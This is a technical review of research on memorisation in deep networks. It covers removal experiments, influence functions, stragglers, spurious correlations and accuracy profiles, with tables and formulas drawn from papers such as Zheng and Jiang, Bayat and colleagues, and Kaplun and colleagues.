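Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text. They used DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and retrained its last two layers and its output layer for each task. The other layers had not been trained on the labels for these tasks, which avoids the problem with Feldman and Zhang's shortcut. The tasks were to tell positive film reviews from negative ones (SST-2, 6,920 training sentences), to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, 10,000 training examples), and to sort questions and answers by topic (Yahoo! Answers, 10,000 training examples).

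They didn't estimate memorisation by retraining. They used an influence function, which calculates from a single trained network what would happen if an example counted slightly less in training:

score(x, y) = −∇P(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, y)

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts that push into a change in the trained parameters. The first term, ∇P(y | x), converts that change into a change in the probability the network gives to the example's own label.

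Annotators had marked the phrases in SST-2 as positive or negative, so Zheng and Jiang could check whether the memorised sentences were atypical. Feldman and Zhang had checked this only by looking at pictures. The table gives the average percentage of positive phrases in a sentence.

| Training sentences | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 10% | 35.8 | 74.0 |
| All | 23.2 | 86.4 |
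| Least memorised 10% | 14.9 | 94.5 |

Memorised negative reviews contained more praise than usual, and memorised positive reviews contained less. Many contained contrasting opinions, such as a review that praises a film's premise before complaining about its clichés. In SNLI, the most memorised examples in which one sentence implies another often relied on rare pairs of words. One depended on knowing that a keyboard can be a piano, a pairing that occurred only twice in the training data.

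Averaged over five retraining runs, deleting the most memorised 30 per cent of SST-2 training examples lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, while deleting a random 30 per cent lowered it by 0.70. The difference amounts to only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, but the other two text datasets showed the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing.

The scores themselves are less certain, because the derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction from it, which is not true of deep networks. Zheng and Jiang checked the scores by running the same removal test on CIFAR-10, where deleting high-scoring pictures again did more damage than random deletion. This shows that the scores pick out useful examples, but not that retraining would identify the same examples as memorised.

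Zheng and Jiang also divided each example's score among its words or pixels, to see which parts the network had to memorise. In the negative reviews, the high-scoring words were often words of praise. In a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat that looked rather like a frog, the high-scoring pixels were around the belly, which gave it that appearance. In a picture of a dog whose body resembled a horse's, the body had high scores and the ordinary-looking head had negative ones. To fit the labels of these examples, the network seems to have learned to disregard misleading features.

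### Training on examples with variable predictions

A researcher can also keep only a chosen part of the data. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swayamdipta and colleagues, sorts examples by their confidence and variability over a single training run. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the correct label across epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. If the probability goes 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 over six epochs, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is about 0.26. An example whose probability stays near 0.95 has high confidence and low variability, and one that stays near 0.05 is low on both.

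Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability "ambiguous", which describes the model's behaviour, though a person may have no doubt about the label. They call examples with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn", and found that many of these were mislabelled.

They then trained RoBERTa-large, a larger pretrained language model, separately on the third of the data with the highest variability, the third that was hardest to learn, and a random third for comparison. They did this for four language tasks (WinoGrande, SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI) and tested the models on in-distribution and shifted data. Their main conclusion was that the high-variability examples contributed most to accuracy on the shifted data.

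This gives some reason to think that the benefit of unusual examples isn't limited to near copies in the same test set. It is weaker evidence about atypical examples, because high variability is not the same as atypicality. The network's predictions for a sentence may be unstable because the sentence lies between two common kinds. An isolated example that the network learns late and then keeps classifying correctly may have only moderate variability. An example that the network hardly ever classifies correctly falls in the hard-to-learn group, along with the labelling errors.

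Models also needed typical examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues reduced the data to a small set of only high-variability examples, training failed. Adding easy examples back helped the model learn. The value of an unusual example therefore depends on what else is in the training set, and a ranking made on the full dataset can be misleading once most of the data is removed.

### Stragglers

Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues found a group of influential examples by tracking how a network's representations change during training (*Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, 2024). In their main experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 20 units learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 8,192 MNIST images. After each epoch, the researchers measured how widely each class was spread in the hidden layer and how far apart the centres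 of the two classes were.

At first, each class contracted and the two classes moved apart. After 30 to 40 epochs this reversed, and the classes slowly spread out and drew closer together. By then the network classified most of the training pictures correctly. Ciceri and colleagues call the ones it still got wrong then "stragglers". There were about 800 of them. Two networks with different random starts shared about 85 per cent of their stragglers, compared with 9 per cent for random sets of the same size. The reversal disappeared when the researchers gave the pictures random labels, so it depends on a real relation between pictures and labels.

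The stragglers were significantly further than other pictures from the centre of their digit class, so they are atypical by that measure, though they did not look obviously odd. Few are likely to be mislabelled, since 8,192 training pictures would include only about 12 wrong labels at the rate Northcutt and colleagues estimated for the MNIST test set.

When Ciceri and colleagues deleted the stragglers and retrained, the reversal disappeared in all 20 runs. Test error rose much more than when they deleted the same number of randomly chosen pictures. They suggest that the stragglers carry information about the exact shape of the boundary between the classes, and that fitting them reduces the separation between ordinary examples.

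Ciceri and colleagues also tested the networks on shifted data, adding increasing amounts of random noise to every pixel of the test pictures. When the noise was strong enough, networks trained without stragglers, which had done worse on clean data, made fewer errors than networks trained on the full set. A finely adjusted boundary is presumably of little use once noise has hidden the details it depends on.

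Ciceri and colleagues caution that their networks were small and fully connected, and that larger image networks may behave differently. In some convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, the trend in the distance between classes still reversed, but the trend in their spread did not. Deleting the stragglers had similar effects on test error in these networks.

Pukowski and Lu extended the method to all ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They gradually removed either the stragglers or the other pictures from the training data, and measured accuracy separately on straggler and non-straggler test pictures. The separate measurements show which test examples benefit, which can't be seen from the overall test error that Ciceri and colleagues measured.

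On MNIST, networks trained on all the data got 97 to 98 per cent of the easy test pictures right but only 18 to 28 per cent of the test stragglers. Networks trained without stragglers got 14 to 19 per cent of the test stragglers right. Adding about 5,000 stragglers to the training set therefore raised accuracy on test stragglers by well under 15 points. Stragglers make up a fourteenth of the data, so this added less than 1 point to overall accuracy. By contrast, adding 3,000 easy pictures to a training set of stragglers raised accuracy on easy test pictures from 50–61 per cent to 90–93 per cent.

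Training on hard examples mostly helped with other hard examples, which agrees with the long-tail theory, but thousands of them produced only a small gain. This may be because the stragglers belong to many subpopulations with little in common. The networks may also have been too weak to use them, since these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 92 per cent, which is low for MNIST. Training on stragglers also helped a little with easy pictures on MNIST and KMNIST, but it made the networks worse at them on Fashion-MNIST. Pukowski and Lu suggest that the cause may be more labelling errors or a more complicated dataset. Feldman's basic model leaves out such effects of hard examples on easy ones.

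The choice of score also affected the outcome. When Pukowski and Lu picked the same number of hard MNIST pictures by the network's low confidence, only about half were stragglers. Networks trained on these low-confidence pictures alone got more than 70 per cent of the easy test pictures right. A removal result therefore applies to the group that a particular score selects, not to hard or atypical examples in general.

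### Larger models and other kinds of memorisation

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended removal experiments to newer kinds of model, but much of it measures something other than label memorisation. Some of the results therefore appear to conflict with Feldman and Zhang's more than they do.

*MultiMem* (2026) studies networks that learn to match different media, such as a video with its description. Every ten epochs, it ranks the training examples by its own memorisation measure, then either removes the top 5 per cent or adds noise to them and regroups them. It treats these examples as harmful, and reports that regrouping them several times reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. It also found that larger models memorised more of the same data, so results from small networks may not fully apply to large ones.

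However, a network has already learned from an example that is removed halfway through training. *MultiMem* attributes a drop in performance in one experiment to acting too late, when too few epochs remained to undo the effects of the memorised examples. Feldman and Zhang's networks, by contrast, never trained on the deleted examples.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image-generating model on 1,024 ImageNet pictures, then retrained it without the ten most memorised. The retrained model had a lower memorisation score, and the paper concludes that removing such pictures is worthwhile for generalisation. That conclusion may not apply to classifiers. A generative model that memorises reproduces its training pictures, which is a failure if the aim is to produce new ones, whereas a classifier that remembers a head-on aeroplane only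 has to label it correctly. The small training set also matters, because a similar model trained on 10,240 ImageNet pictures had a memorisation score of about zero.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that removing memorised text from a language model has limited success after ordinary training, because the components that store the text are entangled with those that generalise. It proposes a training method that keeps the two apart, so that engineers can later remove the stored text without harming performance. The method's advantage grew with model size. This suggests that a model can do without some of what it memorises, but text stored word for word is different from a rare example that helps the model with others of its kind.

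### What a removal experiment can tell

Retraining without an example measures how useful that example is to a given kind of network, alongside a given set of other examples, on a given test set, and the result can change with any of these. For instance, deleting one of two near-duplicates may change nothing, while deleting both may cause the network to misclassify every similar picture in the test set. An ordinary test set may also not reveal a benefit that appears only in new combinations, such as those in the digit-sum experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

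Removing an example also takes away the whole picture, not just a memorised label, so the network loses anything general it might have learned from it about windscreens or undercarriages. Feldman's theorem instead concerns the increase in error when an example stays in the training set but the model fails to fit it. The weight-decay experiment by Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this, because the rare characters stayed in the training data.

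*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues that Feldman and Zhang's score directly measures generalisation. On this reading, the removal results show that examples a model can't predict from the rest of the data are useful, but not that the network has to store them individually to benefit from them.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on reasoning tasks in which some answers were wrong, so the models had to memorise them. One task required two steps, such as naming the mother of someone's boss, which requires first working out who the boss is. When the researchers erased this intermediate result from the model's internal representations, the model also became much worse at producing the memorised wrong answers. The models had therefore memorised the wrong answers partly by using the same computation that produced right answers on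 other examples.

Deleting a training image and retraining can show that the image affects how a network classifies another, but not which shared feature is responsible. If deleting one head-on aeroplane makes a network misclassify another, the two pictures must share something that the network uses, but it could be the shape of the aircraft or the runway beneath it. To find out which, a researcher would have to keep the training picture and change the background of the test picture.

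## Training experiments in which fitted exceptions do not help on new data

A network can label every atypical example in its training set correctly and still misclassify new examples of the same kind. For example, if most cows in a dataset stand on grass and most camels on sand, the network may learn to label pictures with grass as cows and memorise the few cows on sand individually. It then labels every training picture correctly but labels a new picture of a cow on sand as a camel.

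### How memorised exceptions remove the need for a general rule

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, reduce this to a model small enough to analyse. Each picture has a label y, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and a background a, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier receives

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

The core feature x_y represents the animal and varies around y. The spurious feature x_a represents the background and varies around a, and γ sets its strength. The last part, ε, consists of d random numbers, drawn separately for each picture with variance σ², that represent irrelevant details such as the exact position of a stone. In the training data, a equals y with probability ρ. In the test data this probability is 0.5, so cows appear equally often on grass and sand. In the main simulation ρ is 0.9 and γ is 5.

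The classifier computes a weighted sum,

f(x) = w_y x_y + w_a γx_a + w_ε · ε

and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss plus a small penalty on large weights:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The classifier learns the background first. If all the weights start at zero, the first training step changes each one in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. If we ignore the noise, this average is 1 for the animal and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the background. The background input is also 5 times as large, so after one step the background affects the score 4 × 5 = 20 times as much as the animal does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that, under a similar condition, a simplified model of neural networks also learns spurious features faster early in training.

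Once the classifier gets the cows on grass and the camels on sand right by a wide margin, they contribute little loss and hardly change the weights. Most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions. Again leaving out the noise in the first two features, a cow on sand has the score

w_y − γw_a + w_ε · ε

Without the unique details, the last term disappears, and the score is positive only if w_y exceeds γw_a. To fit the few exceptions, the classifier must therefore rely more on the animal than on the background, so it also classifies new cows on sand correctly.

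With the unique details, training can raise the score of one cow on sand through w_ε alone. When d is large, the details of any two pictures are nearly perpendicular, so memorising one picture barely affects the others. The proof by Bayat and colleagues shows that the scores end up close to

- w_y − γw_a + ασ²d for a cow on sand in the training set
- w_y − γw_a for a new cow on sand

where α is a positive number that measures how much the training picture contributes to the final weights. Suppose that w_y is 1, γw_a is 3 and the memorised term is 4. The training picture scores +2 and the new one scores −2. Because the training picture now has a low loss, it no longer pushes w_y upwards, and the classifier goes on relying on the background.

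Their theorem covers both cases in the limit of a very large dataset and a very small penalty. The classifier gets all its training pictures right in both. Without unique details, the probability that its answer on a new picture matches the label approaches 1. When there are unique details, its answer matches the background instead, again with probability approaching 1, if d is much larger than log n and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of training pictures that fit the background rule.

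More data of the same kind makes that last condition easier to meet. With d = 10,000 and σ = 1, γ has to be much larger than 3.3 if m is 900, but only much larger than 0.33 if m is 90,000. In this model, collecting more pictures with the same mix of backgrounds therefore doesn't solve the problem. An ordinary test set may not reveal the problem either, because a classifier that always follows the background gets 90 per cent of the pictures right if the test data have the same mix as the training data. It gets 50 per cent right if the backgrounds are balanced.

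The simulations agree with the theorem. When the pictures had no unique details, the classifier first got the common pictures right and then the exceptions, including new ones. When they had unique details, it reached zero training loss but failed on new exceptions. In a version with two spurious features, accuracy on the rarest group was no better than guessing. The theorem applies only to linear classifiers, and its proof treats the animal and the background as free of noise. Evidence about real networks therefore has to come from experiments on real data.

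### A training method that uses held-out predictions

Bayat and colleagues propose a remedy called memorisation-aware training, or MAT. It starts with two auxiliary networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Every picture is new to one of the two, and MAT uses that network's prediction. These held-out predictions tend to follow the background, even for the exceptions. MAT then trains the main network with the loss

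L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p(· | xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here f gives one score per class, softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and p is the held-out prediction, adjusted for how often such predictions are right.

Suppose that p gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.1 for a cow on sand. Before the main network has learned anything, the loss is 0.11 for the cow on grass and 2.30 for the cow on sand. Each picture pushes the weights with a strength equal to one minus the probability of its label, which is 0.1 on grass and 0.9 on sand. If nine of ten cows are on grass, those nine push the network towards the background rule with a total strength of 0.9, and the one on sand pushes against it with the same strength. These pushes cancel out, while all ten pictures push the network towards recognising the animal.

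The method was tested on two image datasets and two text datasets. Waterbirds consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land, mostly on the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell how two sentences are related, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, it is to tell whether a comment is toxic. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The worst group is the combination of label and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy.

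| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | MAT, average | MAT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |

MAT raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, including by 43 points on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy on three. Two earlier methods had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, just above 90 per cent. For these results, the researchers used known groups in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without that information, the gain on CivilComments shrank to 0.9 points.

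Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds, using an approximation that avoids retraining for every example. After ordinary training, birds on the unusual background had higher scores than birds on the usual one. After MAT, the scores were lower and more similar across groups. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A network that has learned to recognise the bird has less need to memorise exceptions, so lower memorisation could be a result of the better rule rather than its cause.

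### Where networks fit the exceptions

Researchers can test the role of memorisation more directly by disabling the parts of a network that fit the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The team ranked channels, the filters that make up each layer, by two criteria: the size of a channel's weights and the size of its gradient for a given group of pictures. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured how training accuracy changed.

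Accuracy on a minority group (birds on the unusual background) changed by up to 12.0 points, while accuracy on a majority group changed by at most 2.2 points. Replacing the channels with small random values had similar effects. When the researchers searched one layer at a time, they found influential channels in several early layers, not just the last few.

When You and colleagues zeroed the three channels with the largest weights, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.7 points in the training set but only 0.3 points in the test set, as one would expect if the channels stored particular training pictures. But the Waterbirds dataset has only 56 training pictures in that group, so 10.7 points is six pictures. For landbirds on water, zeroing the same channels changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2, which doesn't fit the pattern.

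A larger problem with treating this network as an example of memorised exceptions is that it failed to fit many of them. It correctly classified only 47.8 per cent of the landbirds on water and 69.6 per cent of the waterbirds on land in the training set, so the results are for a partly memorised group.

You and colleagues then tried to stop the network from depending on a few channels. At the start of each epoch of further training, they made a copy of the network without its most influential 0.01 per cent of channels, and trained the full network to produce representations similar to the copy's. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0 to 80.9 per cent for ResNet-50, and from 52.7 to 76.5 per cent for ViT-Small, which has a different architecture. On CelebA, the best gains were about 10 percentage points.

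These gains depended heavily on the settings. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, starting the extra training after 30 epochs instead of 40 gave 65.9 per cent, and stopping it after 10 epochs instead of 20 gave 55.0 per cent, which is worse than no extra training. The procedure also altered the pictures and used a different loss. The comparisons varied the number of channels removed from the copy but didn't include a complete copy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing channels.

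Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *FairDropout*, using CelebA, where blond men make up 1 per cent of the training pictures. For each of 100 blond men and 100 people from other groups, they removed channels one at a time until the network's answer changed, choosing channels whose removal had little effect on other pictures. The answer generally changed after fewer removals for blond men. In about 75 per cent of cases, removing the channels tied to one blond man improved test accuracy on the worst-performing group.

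They then trained a network in which one layer had two kinds of neuron. A fifth of the neurons processed every picture, and each picture was also processed by its own random selection of the rest, which gave the network a place to memorise that picture. With all the neurons active, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45 per cent. With the memorising neurons switched off, the same network reached about 80 per cent. The shared neurons had evidently learned to recognise most blond men, but the memorising neurons interfered with the network's output.

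This result complicates the account from the cow and camel model. Nanfack and Belilovsky cite earlier work which found that networks learn core features as well as spurious ones in ordinary training. Bayat and colleagues used image networks pretrained on ImageNet, which probably already had some features for recognising birds. In such networks, memorising exceptions may make the final answer depend less on the core feature without stopping the network from learning it.

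### Familiar text and unfamiliar problems

A related pattern appears in language models, although memorisation has a different meaning in this evidence. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, a 2024 language model with searchable training text, on familiar and unfamiliar versions of four tasks. For example, the unfamiliar versions of school maths problems used larger numbers, decimals or base-2 arithmetic, and accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent on the originals to 25.6 per cent on these versions.

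The study scores each token, which is a word or part of a word, in the model's written reasoning. It takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most probable at that point and compares their probabilities with their frequencies in the training text:

score = ρ(P(xᵢ | context), f(w, xᵢ)), for i = 1, …, 20

Here ρ is the rank correlation, and f(w, xᵢ) is the number of times token xᵢ follows the preceding words w in the training text. Two other versions count how often each token occurs with important words in the question or in the answer so far. The analysis uses the highest of the three. A high score means the model favours whatever was common in its training text. In one case, the model miscounted the fruits in a list and wrote that one was "appearing 5 times". The wrong "5" had a score of 0.81, because "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase.

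On familiar problems, correct reasoning steps had higher scores than incorrect ones. On unfamiliar problems, the incorrect steps had higher scores. Li and colleagues give averages for a smaller version of the model on two of the tasks:

| Problems | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.392 | 0.356 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.443 | 0.468 |

The differences are small and only correlational. Base-2 arithmetic is also harder, so the model might have made many of the same mistakes without the influence of common phrases. The study does not show that memorised exceptions fail on new data. Common phrases are more like the grass in the cow example, because they lead to the right answer only when the data look familiar.

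### What decides whether memorisation helps

Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorised pictures can help with similar ones is compatible with the failure on new cows on sand, and Bayat and colleagues cite it as a case of helpful memorisation. Whether memorisation helps depends mostly on whether the features the network uses to fit an exception recur in new examples. Fitting a head-on aeroplane through the shape of its windscreen may help with the next head-on aeroplane, but fitting a cow on sand through the position of a stone does nothing for the next cow on sand. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, because its coupling condition fails in the cow and camel model, where the classifier gives a training picture and a new picture of a cow on sand opposite labels.

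It also matters whether the network could have learned a better rule. In Feldman's basic model, the labels of rare subpopulations follow no pattern that the learner can find, so memorising them doesn't take the place of learning a better rule. Cows on sand do follow a general rule, since they look like other cows, and they are evidence against the background rule. A network that learned to recognise the animal would fit them too, and would have the same perfect training accuracy as a network that relied on the background and memorised the exceptions.

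Deleting the exceptions and retraining can understate how useful they are. A network that has memorised its training pictures of cows on sand already misclassifies new ones, so deleting those pictures from the training set might hardly change its test accuracy. The pictures would then seem useless, even though a different training method could have used them to learn a better rule.

Weak unique details can help a network learn the correct rule despite errors in the labels. Bayat and colleagues fitted curves to points with random errors, training each model until its loss was almost zero. When the inputs contained weak unique details, the model learned the true curve and used the details to fit the errors, so it still predicted new points well. When the details were ten times as strong, the model relied on them too much and learned the curve only partly. With no unique details, the model had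 to bend its curve to fit every error, and it predicted new points poorly. Unique details therefore do harm when they let a network fit the data without learning the correct rule.

### Comparing training and held-out accuracy within a group

A practical check follows from all this: measure accuracy on the same atypical group in the training data and in held-out data. The Waterbirds network studied by You and colleagues gives these results, in per cent:

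| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6 | 96.3 | 1.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8 | 35.7 | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6 | 57.0 | 12.7 |

The gap between a group's training and test accuracy estimates how much of the training accuracy depends on memorising individual pictures. Here it is about 12 points for both minority groups and close to zero for the others. The accuracies themselves are just as informative, because the network whose accuracy fell from 48 to 36 per cent misses nearly two thirds of the new birds in the group, while one that fell from 100 to 88 would have the same gap and still recognise most of them.

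Researchers can't tell from the gap whether memorisation prevented the network from learning something better, because a group of unrelated unusual examples would also have a gap. To find out, they need to train a second network on the same data in a different way. On CelebA, the large gain from MAT shows that the training pictures contained enough information to classify most of the worst group.

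The groups have to be defined in the same way in the training and held-out sets, without using how well the network classifies the pictures. If a researcher picks training pictures for their high memorisation scores, a gap is guaranteed. Background or camera angle is a safer basis, but someone has to suspect that it matters and label the pictures for it. Small groups also give imprecise estimates. With 50 held-out pictures, the standard error of the accuracy can be as high as 7 points, so a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance. With 400 pictures, the standard error is at most 2.5 points.

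## How many trained models behave on single atypical test examples

A network can't have memorised a held-out image, but it may classify one correctly by luck, and another training run may not repeat the success. For example, if networks classify each of 1,000 atypical test images correctly in 20 per cent of runs, two runs get about 200 right each but have only about 40 of those in common.

### Lucky answers and repeated runs

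The number of correct answers doesn't reveal how much of a network's success on atypical images is luck. Suppose a test set has 1,000 such images. If networks have a 20% chance of getting each one right, a training run will average 200 correct answers, but two runs will share only about 40. If networks always get the same 200 right and the other 800 wrong, each run will also score 200, but two runs will share all of them. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer on image i, two independent runs are expected to share Σ pᵢ² correct answers. A second run therefore gives a rough estimate of how much of a list of successes is luck, but finding out which images the luck affects takes many more runs. The estimated chance for a single image has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points after ten runs and up to 7 after 50.

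In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested another possibility, that a run which gets an unusual image right has simply produced a better network. Jordan trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. One test image got the correct label in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If the two successes were independent, 21.97 per cent of the networks should have got both images right, and 21.84 per cent did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of images in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

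Jordan also split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A correct answer on one difficult image is therefore almost no evidence that a network is better than others trained by the same procedure.

Overall accuracy hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points around an average of 94.42 per cent, but the set of misclassified images changed considerably. If errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², where pᵢ is the probability that a run misclassifies image i. Jordan used this formula to calculate a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which implies that Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 210. A typical network makes about 558 errors on the 10,000 test images, so a second run would correct about 210 of them and make about 210 new ones.

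These results apply to networks trained for a long time and tested on in-distribution data. After short training, the networks that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other. Some networks were also really better than others on shifted data, even though they differed only in the random seed.

### Accuracy profiles

Repeated runs of one training procedure give the chance of a correct answer at one level of overall accuracy. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, measured how this chance changes as networks improve. They call the resulting curve an accuracy profile. For an image x with label y, it is

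A(p) = Pr[h(x) = y, with h trained until its overall accuracy is p]

The definition allows networks to improve through more data, more parameters or more training. The experiments varied only training time, so the weaker networks were earlier versions of the stronger ones. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 50 networks, each on a different random sample of 10,000 training images, and tested them twice per epoch for 30 epochs.

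They describe four types of image:

- *Easy* images, which even weak networks usually get right.
- *Hard* images, which even strong networks get wrong.
- *Compatible* images, on which the chance of a correct answer stays close to overall accuracy.
- *Non-monotone* images, on which stronger networks do worse than weaker ones over part of the range.

To sort images into these types, Kaplun and colleagues first add up all the falls in the profile:

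score = ∫ max{0, −A′(p)} dp

An image with a score above 0.1 is non-monotone. Any other image takes the label of the nearest of three template curves: A(p) = 1 for easy, A(p) = 0 for hard and A(p) = p for compatible. This table applies the rule to five invented pictures of aeroplanes. The columns give the chance that a model classifies each picture correctly at five levels of overall accuracy.

| Picture | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Type |
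|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Easy |
| Distant speck | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Hard |
| Oblique view | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Compatible |
| Head-on view | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Compatible |
| Aeroplane towed by a truck | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Non-monotone |

The last picture has a score of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The head-on view's profile looks nothing like the oblique view's, but it also counts as compatible because a sudden jump in the middle of the range is closer to the diagonal than to either flat line. Over the full range, any single jump from 0 to 1 counts as compatible if it happens between about 18 and 82 per cent overall accuracy. At 70 per cent accuracy, a network is certain to classify the head-on view correctly, but its answer on the oblique view still depends partly on luck. The value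 of the profile at a network's own accuracy is therefore more useful than the type.

Random variation can also make an image look non-monotone, because the score adds up every fall in the profile without subtracting the rises. Kaplun and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture on ImageNet, so without smoothing, the profile falls by 0.1 whenever the number of networks that classify the image correctly drops by one. Two such drops are enough to pass the threshold.

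Some images from other distributions are easy. For example, even weak ImageNet networks correctly label a shed painted to look like a school bus, so we can learn little about how good a network is from its success on this image.

A network's full output probabilities can help explain a profile. In one image labelled "Dalmatian", only the stronger networks also recognise a football, and they do worse on the image because this draws them away from the expected label. In another, weak networks mistake a coffee mug for a Dalmatian because of the dog drawn on its side, while stronger networks recognise the mug. Kaplun and colleagues suggest that weaker networks rely more on local detail and stronger ones more on overall shape.

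Non-monotone images are a problem for a simple model of difficulty from 2019, in which the chance of a correct answer is

Pr[correct] = Φ(s − d)

Suppose a network's chance of classifying an image correctly is Φ(s − d), where s is the network's skill, d is the image's difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. More skill then always helps. If d is 1, raising s from 0 to 2 raises the chance from 16 to 84 per cent. Kaplun and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct answer can't fall as performance improves under ideal Bayesian inference either, which updates correct starting beliefs on each new piece of data. In real networks, however, a weaker network can be more likely than a stronger one to get an atypical image right, so further training may not preserve a weak network's correct answer.

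### Pretrained networks

Falling profiles were much rarer in pretrained networks. Kaplun and colleagues compared networks trained only on CIFAR-10 with networks pretrained on 32×32-pixel ImageNet images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They used the ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 architectures. With pretraining, most CIFAR-10 test images became compatible and few remained non-monotone.

Pretraining affected the profiles much more than architecture did. At the same overall accuracy, the profiles of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch were closer to those of a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to those of a pretrained ResNet-18. Two networks with 80 per cent overall accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how likely they are to classify the same atypical image correctly.

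One likely reason is that pretraining supplies examples that CIFAR-10 lacks. A head-on view of an aeroplane may be rare among the 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 but less isolated once a network has also trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the training also differed. The pretrained networks had three epochs of fine-tuning on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a tenth of the initial learning rate, while the others had 30 epochs on 10,000 images. The shorter, gentler training could explain some of the difference in the profiles.

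### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues then collected non-monotone images into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. They started with the test images of CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. To remove ambiguous and mislabelled images, they fine-tuned CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, on the CIFAR-10 training set and kept only the images it labelled correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, computed each remaining image's non-monotonicity score, and took the 100 highest-scoring images from each class.

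On the resulting 1,000 images, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points as accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set rose from 60 to 80 per cent. The researchers had selected the images because ResNet-18 networks got worse on them, so the selection itself would produce a fall for ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 was not used in the selection but showed the same pattern. This is much better evidence that the two architectures get worse on these images for a shared reason, and it suggests that the fall isn't just random variation in the networks used to select them.

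Pretrained networks improved on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. The filter had removed every image that the fully fine-tuned CLIP model got wrong, so CLIP's accuracy was bound to rise to 100 per cent by the end of fine-tuning. The results for the ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet are more informative, though the filter may have raised their scores too if the images that are easy for CLIP are also easy for them. CINIC-10 also includes shrunken ImageNet pictures, so the pretraining data for these networks may have contained some of the test images or very similar ones.

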